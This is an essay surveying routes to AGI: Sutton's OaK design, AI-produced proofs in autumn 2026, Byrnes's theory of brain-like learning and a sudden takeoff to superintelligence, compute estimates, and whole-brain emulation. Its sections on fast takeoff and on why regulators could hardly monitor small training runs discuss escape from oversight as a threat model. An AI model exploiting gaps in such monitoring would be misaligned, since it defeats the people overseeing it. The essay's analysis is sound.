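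By June 2026 Sutton had made the objection more precise, arguing that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the good ones. A model that only imitates text produces variations but can't tell which are good. He exempted systems that also test their own output, and according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he credits several of them with true discovery, including the formal mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code. A proof checker or a failing program supplies the evaluation that imitation lacks. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had similarly called imitation and learning from experience complementary in a follow-up for Dwarkesh Podcast, and current training combines the two.

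In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a different kind of system. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* gives its long-term goal as an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. The agent is meant to learn without storing or replaying data, so it would not use the replay that the Atari player borrowed.

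The design behind the company, called OaK for "options and knowledge", is a form of reinforcement learning with a world model. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of it learns continually, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system adjusts as it learns. The agent sets its own learning tasks. When it notices a feature of its situation, it learns a skill, or "option", for bringing that feature about, and then learns what tends to follow from using the skill. It can then plan in large steps. Sutton says a proper world model should be able to answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make you happy, which no physics simulation would reveal.

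OaK cannot be built yet. Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports that Sutton admitted this at a conference in July and thought AGI might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. The missing part is reliable continual learning, but in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls the tendency of networks to overwrite old knowledge "totally curable". He also estimates that LLMs account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. He therefore disagrees with the LLM companies about which general method to scale, but both expect to succeed without copying the brain's structure.

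### The results of autumn 2026

Steven Byrnes made a stronger claim than Sutton's in 2025, arguing that LLMs cannot work things out far beyond what humans have already done. In his view, an LLM can recombine and slightly extend what is in its training data, but it cannot build up a large body of new understanding as human mathematicians have over the centuries.

The first test came from theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had replaced the 2 with a smaller number, but the exponent still grew in proportion to n, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that it always would. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm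 for 3-SAT* gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Whether P equals NP remains open, because the new running time can still grow faster than any fixed power of n.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points with a real part of ½. The proof is written in the proof-checking language Lean and runs to 17 million lines. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it on 21 November,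 after volunteers had run it through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Towards the end, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that Claude's advances went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. It also reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was delighted by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI. No human yet understands the whole proof.

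Byrnes's claim has therefore failed in mathematics. A person chose the direction for the Riemann proof, but this is only weak support for the claim, because mathematicians had been choosing directions for 167 years without proving it. For 3-SAT, the central idea came without a person's help. The systems also needed nothing new from neuroscience. They used search and learning on a huge scale, as the bitter lesson recommends, and a checker supplied the evaluation that Sutton asks for.

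This evidence is limited because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, but many other kinds of discovery have no such test. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, published by Asimov Press in March 2026, argues that current AI is good at predicting measurements but not set up to replace one framework with a simpler one. Its example is James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced separate laws of electricity and magnetism with four equations. The equations implied waves that nobody had detected and that later made radio possible. A system trained to predict electrical measurements might have predicted them perfectly without ever arriving at radio.

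The 3-SAT result is some evidence against this. People simplified the proof within days, which suggests that the AI had found a compact new idea rather than just checking many cases. Nobody can tell whether the Riemann proof contains a new way of understanding the primes or only a very long argument from known ideas until someone has understood its 17 million lines.

AI is also moving quickly into AI research, a less tidy field than mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, from ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and much of it has numerical scores that an agent can try to raise. But the work also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, and there is no checker for those decisions.

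### What the sceptics can still point to

The sceptics' best remaining evidence is that LLMs do not learn permanently while in use. Byrnes has continued to press this point, arguing in an article that readers discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that training a system by imitation cannot give it the ability to learn continually. One reader quotes him as believing, though not arguing there, that developers cannot turn the later stages of LLM training into real continual learning either.

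The same reader suggests that the obstacle is partly commercial. Companies replace their leading models every few months, so what a model learned on the job would soon be out of date. Each business customer would also need its own copy and have to start again with every new version. If that is right, companies may have left the problem unsolved because solving it wasn't profitable. But a crude solution would be of little use. Another reader calculates that an agent that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a new employee picks up in five or ten.

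The autumn's proofs make the gap look less serious. An agent can store its findings outside its weights, and a library of checked Lean files lets it build on earlier results for weeks without relearning them. This works well for knowledge that can be written down exactly, but less well for the skills a salesperson or a surgeon gains from practice, which AGI would also need.

Byrnes's other test is whether an AI could found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business with no human help. No AI is known to have done so. It is a good test of abilities that mathematics leaves out, because a founder has to pursue one goal for years, gets slow and ambiguous feedback, and keeps meeting problems that no textbook covers. The work that Claude leads at Anthropic does not pass the test because people still supervise that work.

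This test has weaknesses as a measure of what LLMs can do, though. Almost no human passes it. An AI could also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, for example because the law requires a company to have human directors. And because an AI that passed would already be extremely capable, people could keep taking reassurance from failures until very late. An AI could fail today and already outperform people at most of the separate tasks involved.

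### If a new idea is needed after all

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, that AGI may not be far away even if the sceptics are right that LLMs cannot become AGI. He thinks AGI will very probably use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Well-known critics such as LeCun and Gary Marcus mostly think the field went wrong at the transformer. Alexander concludes that the idea LLMs are missing may be about as big as the transformer, which appeared in 2017, or at most as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

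To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which a thing that has lasted for a certain time can be expected to last about as long again. In its simplest form, if a years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of still waiting after another t years is

a / (a + t)

With a = 9, there is a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within three years and a 50% chance that it comes within nine. For an idea as big as deep learning, a is 16, and those times rise to a little over five years and sixteen years. People who expect LLMs to reach AGI unaided often give similar dates.

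He expects the actual wait to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI has begun to help them. A new design also wouldn't need years of scaling up. That took developers most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, but the data centres now exist. He says nobody seems to be in a hurry because companies have little reason to gamble on an alternative while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalled, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals and then resume scaling from there.

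The formula is the weakest part of Alexander's argument. It relies on two dates from a list of breakthroughs compiled with hindsight, and it estimates the wait for some large advance, while AGI may need a particular one, or several. The claim about existing proposals is also uncertain, since the inventor of one of them, OaK, cannot build it yet. But Alexander only needs to show that "LLMs are not enough" is a poor reason for confidence that AGI is decades off. These objections don't refute that, because a sceptic who predicts decades would still need a reason to expect an unusually long wait.

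### How much AI takes from neuroscience

If AI needs a new idea, one way to estimate how likely it is to come from brain research is to count how often AI papers cite neuroscience. A citation analysis in *NeuroAI*, The Transmitter's collection of articles on the two fields, finds a real and growing connection between them, but a narrow one that consists largely of shared tools. A tool such as a method of analysing data can pass between the fields without conveying any idea about how brains work.

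Two replies in the same collection dispute the gloomy reading. One points out that the number of brain-inspired AI papers is substantial and rising, even though the field as a whole is growing faster, and that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. Such parallels are weak evidence of borrowing, however, as the independent discovery of the dopamine formula showed. The other reply argues that citations miss the influence people carry with them from one field to another. This is plausible, since an engineer who uses a convolutional network today has no reason to cite Hubel and Wiesel, and Demis Hassabis took a doctorate in neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind, whose Atari player used replay. But this sort of influence is hard to count, so it is unclear how large it is or whether it is shrinking.

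In an October 2026 interview in the same series, David Sussillo describes neuroscience and AI as fields that began together, have since diverged and might still meet. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine, referring to artificial networks, that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". This suggests that neuroscience mattered most to AI early on, when a single borrowed mechanism could start a whole line of research. Its recent contribution to the leading systems is small by every measure tried so far. That record doesn't rule out another large contribution, since one good learning rule would matter more than thousands of citations.

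### Language models as brain researchers

The two camps could also meet if LLMs find the brain's algorithms themselves, which they might. Byrnes believes the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple, so in 2025 he had to explain why nobody had found it yet. He used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, as an analogy for an idea that could be simple and still take people a very long time to find. AI has since helped to settle the hypothesis in six weeks, so the analogy now suggests, though he didn't intend it to, that AI might find such an idea quickly. The 3-SAT algorithm is a better example of a simple idea that people took a long time to find, because experts had overlooked simpler versions of its proof for decades.

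The same sort of search is a promising way to find a learning algorithm. An agent can write a candidate, train a small network with it, and measure whether the network learns a new task while still performing the old ones. This process includes all three of Sutton's steps. If Byrnes is right that the brain's algorithm would run on modest hardware, these trials would also need little computing power. The agent could take hints from recordings of neurons and maps of their connections, or it could ignore biology and arrive at the same algorithm independently, as Sutton and Barto did with the prediction error.

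The search could still fail, because many methods that work in small networks stop working in large ones, and a test of forgetting may not measure whatever else makes human learning so efficient. But for it to succeed, LLMs would only have to be good enough at AI research to find the design that replaces them, even if they could not become superintelligent themselves.

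## The case that a brain-like learning algorithm would reach superintelligence suddenly

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that someone will eventually find the brain's main learning algorithm, and that it will then go from looking unimportant to producing superintelligence within two years. "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff. Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* criticises an older version, in which a machine goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. That version usually relies on the machine repeatedly redesigning itself, which Byrnes thinks is unnecessary. His forecast depends instead on the theory that most human intelligence comes from one general way of learning.

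### The learning and steering subsystems

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain by which parts have to learn before they become useful. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Evolution supplied its learning rules and general wiring plan, but its billions or trillions of adjustable settings start out random, as in an untrained neural network. Early in life, its output may therefore do little more than make the limbs twitch.

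The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and it works from birth because the genome specifies it in detail. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists which forms each state requires. One of its rules might be to raise goosebumps when the body is cold. A longer rule might be that when the body is underfed, the subsystem should produce hunger, reduce fertility, dull pain and reward the cortex for getting food.

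These rewards explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward gaining social status. Similarly, one training method can produce a chess program or a Go program, depending on which game supplies the reward.

Each subsystem also needs its own sensory processing. Mice run from a dark patch that expands overhead, because it is often a diving bird. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise such patches, but the neurons that do so differ from one mouse to the next, so no gene could connect them to the escape circuit. The brainstem therefore has a second visual system, the superior colliculus, whose inborn detectors are always in the same place. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for smell.

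Byrnes admits that his division resembles the discredited "triune brain", in which evolution added an emotional layer and then a rational one to a reptilian core. He rejects that history because the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of all the parts. He thinks the learning subsystem later grew disproportionately large. The telencephalon, roughly the cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. The trend fits his claim that flexible intelligence requires a large learning subsystem. But relative size can't fully explain differences in intelligence, since some parrots reach 77% and humans are only 8 points ahead of chimpanzees.

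### Thought Assessors

The steering subsystem has to react to things that evolution could not foresee. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who supports the theory in an essay for Asterisk, gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, largely because of a negative signal in the steering subsystem. But the steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. Those concepts are in the cortex, in neurons whose locations no gene could specify.

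Byrnes's solution is a type of circuit he calls a Thought Assessor. It is part of the learning subsystem, probably in and around the striatum, and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal that otherwise seems safe detects mild signs of danger, such as tickling or a playful swipe. Researchers have found laughter circuits of this kind in tickled rats.

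Suppose a father often tickles his baby. At first the baby laughs only at the touch, because the inborn circuit responds to it. The laughter assessor receives signals from many neurons in the cortex, including some that are active when the father's hands hover and others that are active when a lamp is on. The hands usually hover just before a laugh, so the connections from the first group of neurons to the assessor grow stronger. The lamp is on just as often when the baby isn't laughing, so the connections from the second group weaken. Eventually the assessor can predict a laugh from the sight of the hands alone, and the steering subsystem can act on that prediction before the father touches the baby.

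As the child grows, the cortex learns more abstract patterns, which the assessor can also use. Peekaboo, a mock threat and an awkward remark at dinner all combine a little danger with safety. The steering subsystem doesn't need to represent a joke, because the assessor sends it only a prediction about a reaction it already controls. The laughter also trains the cortex by marking the situation as playful or friendly. Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of assessors, for reactions such as crying, goosebumps and flight. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, much like the value estimate that dopamine errors correct.

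Marblestone draws a lesson for AI from this theory. He argues that engineers have largely mastered two parts of a learning system, its architecture and its learning rule, but have barely explored the third, its training signals. His "sweet lesson" is what neuroscience could teach them about these signals, especially for alignment. It is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson, because a machine given a richer set of rewards still has to learn for itself how to earn them.

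### Evidence from mice, birds and flies

If the theory is right, the steering subsystem should have more specialised parts than the learning subsystem, because each instinct needs its own circuit while a general learner can repeat one design. Marblestone cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is weak support for the theory, because those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, and might need many cell types even if they never trained the cortex.

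Songbirds provide stronger evidence. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note moves closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and it performs the song without revising it. Byrnes's theory accounts for this with an assessor that judges how well the bird's song matches the adult's. Recordings of the dopamine neurons show that a brain can compute rewards from learned memories, but not that it uses a Thought Assessor to do so.

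In fruit flies, about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron signal to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. This suggests many separate training signals instead of one general reward, although Byrnes proposes hundreds or thousands for people. Laboratories led by Catherine Dulac and David Anderson have also traced loneliness and mating in mice to particular circuits in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes would expect social instincts to be.

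There is also a working model of how simple inborn cues can lead to complex concepts. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a program that started with a detector for one object setting another in motion, used this cue to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn where people are looking. Marblestone still considers the details of Byrnes's theory far from validated. He thinks proper tests would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

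### Does the cortex have inborn modules?

The forecast depends most on Byrnes's belief that the cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere, with some inborn differences in wiring and settings. Linguists and psychologists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that evolution also gave people specialised mental modules, especially for language. If those modules are in the cortex and account for much of human intelligence, engineers would have to discover each one as well as the general algorithm.

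Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar although they had not grown up with a grammatical language, and both sides can use this example. Byrnes uses it in *Foom & Doom 1* to show that people don't learn by imitation in the way LLMs do. A reader asked whether the children could do this only because humans have a hard-coded "language instinct". Byrnes answered that, with some caveats, he sees grammar as a product of general ability. He argued that the language areas look much like the rest of the cortex, and that people also nest one structure inside another when they recognise a picture within a picture or make a plan within a plan.

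Similar anatomy is only modest evidence, because small differences in wiring could matter a great deal. People born blind use parts of the visual cortex to read Braille, which is stronger evidence for Byrnes because it shows that at least some of the cortex has no fixed job. But he also thinks people have some inborn help, with the brainstem directing a newborn's attention to faces and speech. He thinks an AGI may need a similar bias early in its training, along with curiosity. His forecast could still be right if people need that bias, but it would be in doubt if they needed an inborn grammar, which would probably be much harder to copy.

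### From the cortex to a sudden takeoff

Byrnes treats the cortex as proof that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed it little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people used this same design to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. Neuroscientists have published dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, but the simulations based on them are still rudimentary, so he thinks nobody has found this core yet.

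The case that such an algorithm exists is stronger than the case that AI lacks it. Marblestone, who otherwise supports Byrnes, thinks engineers have largely mastered learning rules. A reader who has modelled the basal ganglia suggests that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that LLMs mainly lack the brain's other parts. If so, developers could add those parts to LLMs one at a time, and progress might be gradual. But the cortex keeps learning for decades, which transformers cannot yet do, so they are still missing something important.

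Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, assumes millions. Byrnes attributes the difference to how LLMs learn. They became useful quickly by imitating human writing, but he believes human knowledge limits how far imitation can take them. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding from nothing, so most of the work would come before anyone took notice.

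His analogy is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go far beyond it. Developers could improve a human-level brain-like system in obvious ways, such as making it larger and faster or running many copies that share what they learn. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he said that a million cooperating copies that think a hundred times faster than people would already be a superintelligence.

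Byrnes uses a formula from Bostrom to compare his forecast with others:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect LLMs to take off quickly generally think improving them will get harder, but AI researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone has the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort would be enough for a fast takeoff, and self-improvement would only make it faster.

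He puts that period at between zero and two years. At the short end, the system would reach both human-level ability and superintelligence in a single training run, perhaps in the same week. It would still not know everything. If asked about cryptocurrency, for example, it might have to spend a day reading and experimenting, but it would then understand the subject better than any human expert.

Byrnes thinks superintelligence is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, counting from 2025, but says that nobody really knows. Like Scott Alexander, he argues that a new design could develop faster than LLMs did, because the data centres and experts already exist. But some discoveries take decades. These points make the range plausible but do little to narrow it. In the 2026 interview, Byrnes conceded that LLMs have become more powerful than he would have guessed. He no longer says that they will "plateau",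 but he still expects a different kind of AI to overtake them suddenly.

### Checking the compute claim

Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI and run it at human speed. He says training would take a thousandth of the computation used for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his claim implies about 2 × 10²².

One way to check this is to multiply the brain's operations per second by the length of a childhood. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, but the brain's speed is much less certain. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He also cited Hans Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, derived from the retina. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ and judged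 that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 18 years | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,500 times less | 88,000 times less |
| 10¹⁴ | 5.7 × 10²² | 350 times less | 8,800 times less |
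| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 35 times less | 880 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 3 times more | 9 times less |

Byrnes's figure corresponds to a brain that performs about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is near the bottom of the range. At the middle of the range, a childhood would take more computing power than he says, but still far less than training an LLM.

Training on a single graphics card is harder to defend. A fast gaming card performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would need over six years to carry out 2 × 10²². Byrnes says training on one card might take many months, but to finish that quickly the machine would have to learn from much less experience than a child gets. However, he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, ten of them would finish in 23 days, which is close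 to the couple of weeks he predicts.

Memory is another problem. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and a reader of the post calculated that storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. A leading gaming card holds 32 gigabytes. Even if a hundredth as many settings were enough, and each took only two bits, they would fill 250 gigabytes, which would fit on ten H100s but not on any gaming card.

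These calculations also leave out evolution. Another reader asked why the estimate should count one lifetime but not some of the trial and error that produced the brain. The omission matters little if the cortex starts nearly empty. But if the cortex has important inborn structure, researchers would have to find that structure themselves, which could take much more computing power than learning during a childhood.

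### Would someone have found it already?

Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies seldom appear in a sudden leap that could have happened years earlier, with a few exceptions such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. These are weak comparisons to AI research, because the wheeled suitcase never had thousands of well-funded scientists looking for it. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help much either. The Lean proof is enormous, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft written without AI. Neither looks like a short idea that everyone had missed, though a simpler proof may still turn up.

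The long search for the brain's algorithm is therefore evidence that finding it will be hard. It is weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, because an algorithm that takes decades to discover could still be easy to improve.

### Would language models get there first?

If LLMs reached superintelligence first, a brain-like algorithm would arrive in a world that already had it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he believes LLMs will never get that far but declines to argue the point. In the 2026 interview, he gives their lack of continual learning as a reason. People built up language, science and a world economy over thousands of years with no outside help. Byrnes doubts that millions of LLMs in a sealed virtual world could do the same, even in that much time, because they can't keep learning.

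The proofs of autumn 2026 are evidence against part of this view. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many familiar ideas. His first impression of the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis was that it used something "completely different". If that impression holds up, an LLM has helped do more than recombine known ideas. But Byrnes's main point is about building new ideas on top of one another for generations, and six weeks of work on one theorem doesn't test that.

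LLMs might also discover the brain-like algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts it, but says he isn't sure he would care, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. It would still affect his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, because AI systems able to make such a discovery would probably have changed the world already.

### Would takeoff be slower?

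Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the most detailed criticism in comments under the post. He accepts that a new kind of AI could overtake LLMs but expects weaker, less efficient versions to come first. Companies with large data centres could make those versions useful by running them on far more hardware. He thinks someone would automate much of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

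Byrnes challenged supporters of a slow takeoff to name a bottleneck that would allow impressive results but delay superintelligence for long. Greenblatt names efficiency. An early system might match top experts while using a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain, and closing that gap would take time. This is a good answer because the data centres for LLMs already exist, and their owners would have strong reason to try a promising but inefficient method on them.

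Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with imitation of human writing, so that it becomes useful earlier and improves more smoothly. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. He argues that people who hear something they don't understand usually say "huh?" instead of learning to repeat it. Greenblatt replies that people learn a lot from one another, and that developers only need to find some way to use the data. Greenblatt seems more likely to be right, since developers already combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

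They also disagree about AlphaZero. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a level far beyond the human champion took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He puts this gain at 5.5 standard deviations (a measure of how far a player is from the average), or about 2 to 4 for each tenfold increase in computing power. For AI that is matching the best humans more generally, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2, so the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times the computing power. If he is right, AlphaZero is a poor guide to how quickly general intelligence improves.

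Another commenter argues that evolution works through small changes that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm may combine, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers could find a few of them and then spend years on the rest. A third commenter answers that the modern steam engine also developed step by step, but a copy built piece by piece may do nothing until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly expects a partial copy of the brain's algorithm to do nothing that existing AI can't do better, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly finished.

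That reply depends on what counts as an impressive result. For Byrnes, it means doing important things that LLMs cannot, and LLMs can do much more now than when he wrote. A new algorithm that outperformed the systems of late 2026 would be much closer to superintelligence than one that outperformed those of 2025. This makes his claim of a short final stretch more likely to come true, but it also means that the world would already be used to very capable AI.

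Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to an extreme version of the scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. He expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, and perhaps a decade. Byrnes's upper limit of two years falls within that range, so they disagree more about who will build superintelligence and how much warning there will be than about how long it will take. By August 2026, Greenblatt thought that fully automated AI research could fit four or five years of progress into one (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026).

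### What regulators could do

Byrnes expects that once researchers have developed the algorithm, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Many plans for regulating AI assume that only a few companies can afford the necessary data centres. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A system that needed 5.7 × 10²³ operations would fall below that threshold by a factor of 17. Byrnes thinks that monitoring what large data centres are running would help a little, but that governments could hardly keep track of every group with ten H100s.

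Byrnes is equally pessimistic about controlling the research. The people he worries about experiment with small models and publish their results and code. When the United States restricted exports of an encryption algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and a court ruled the restrictions unconstitutional. He also fears that campaigns against LLMs help researchers who are trying to replace LLMs, because those researchers can present their methods as safer. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group opposes more capable AI, whatever method produces it.

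A leading group could slow down and test its system only if it kept the algorithm secret and had a long lead. Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best, so he wants researchers to work out alignment and testing methods now, while brain-like AI still seems unimportant.

His pessimism about regulation doesn't depend on the gaming card. A commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Thousands of companies and universities could afford that. But if the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, a childhood's worth would cost about $38 million at 2025 prices, and regulators would have far fewer groups to watch.

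Regulators would have the best chance if Greenblatt is right that the first working versions will use computing power inefficiently. Those versions would run in large data centres, where governments could detect them, and it might be a year or more before small groups could build their own. To use that time, governments would need rules that already covered every large training run, whatever kind of AI it produced.

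## Copying a whole brain into a computer

Whole-brain emulation depends more on measurement than Steven Byrnes's route to superintelligence does, which requires someone to work out how the cortex learns. Most of the progress so far has been with worms, fish and flies.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the original, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. Their example is an LLM trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

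### The three steps

Researchers first record a living brain at work. Electrodes can pick up the electrical signals, or spikes, of several thousand neurons at once. Researchers can also genetically alter neurons to glow when active, then film them through a microscope. This method has recorded about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but it usually takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. Nobody has yet recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron. On the report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues give the best results as about half of the 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and about 80% of the brain of a zebrafish larva.

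Max Schons, who led the project, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a full recording would require measuring every neuron 200 times a second. That would produce 14 billion data points a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Current methods measure a million neurons 20 times a second, which yields 20 million data points a second, so they fall short by a factor of 700 for the mouse and 860,000 for the human.

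The second step is to map the connections from slices of the dead animal's brain. Software traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people then correct its mistakes, such as breaking one neuron into pieces or fusing two. Schons reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts the human work by a factor of about 80. Expansion microscopy, another recent method, swells the tissue to up to twenty times its size so that an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. Dyes can then reveal which proteins each neuron contains, something electron microscopes mostly can't do.

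In the third step, researchers give each neuron an equation, connect the equations according to the map, and adjust their settings until the model reproduces the recorded activity. They test the model against recordings that weren't used to adjust it, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body, since an animal's movements change what it senses next. Different settings can produce the same activity, so recordings alone often can't show which settings are right. Researchers therefore also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off in a living animal, a technique called optogenetics, and check whether the model responds in the same way.

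### The simplest model neuron

Many brain models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Like the model neuron of McCulloch and Pitts, it adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, but it also keeps a fading trace of recent inputs. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fruit fly:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

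dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, so the input fades faster than the voltage. When a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if the synapses are excitatory, and falls by the same amount if they are inhibitory. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

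A resting neuron therefore has to gain 7 millivolts to fire. Solving the equations shows that a single burst of input raises the voltage by at most 16% of the burst's initial size, because most of the burst fades before the voltage can respond. To produce a 7-millivolt rise, the burst has to start at about 44 millivolts, which takes about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once. Fewer synapses are enough if their signals arrive in quick succession.

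This model treats all neurons as identical, whatever their shape or type. It leaves out electrical junctions between cells, long-range chemical signals, and internal states such as hunger. Its connection strengths never change, so it can't learn. It also assumes that neurons are silent until something stimulates them, which seems to have caused at least one wrong prediction. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom does this by silencing another neuron that normally holds the movement back. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

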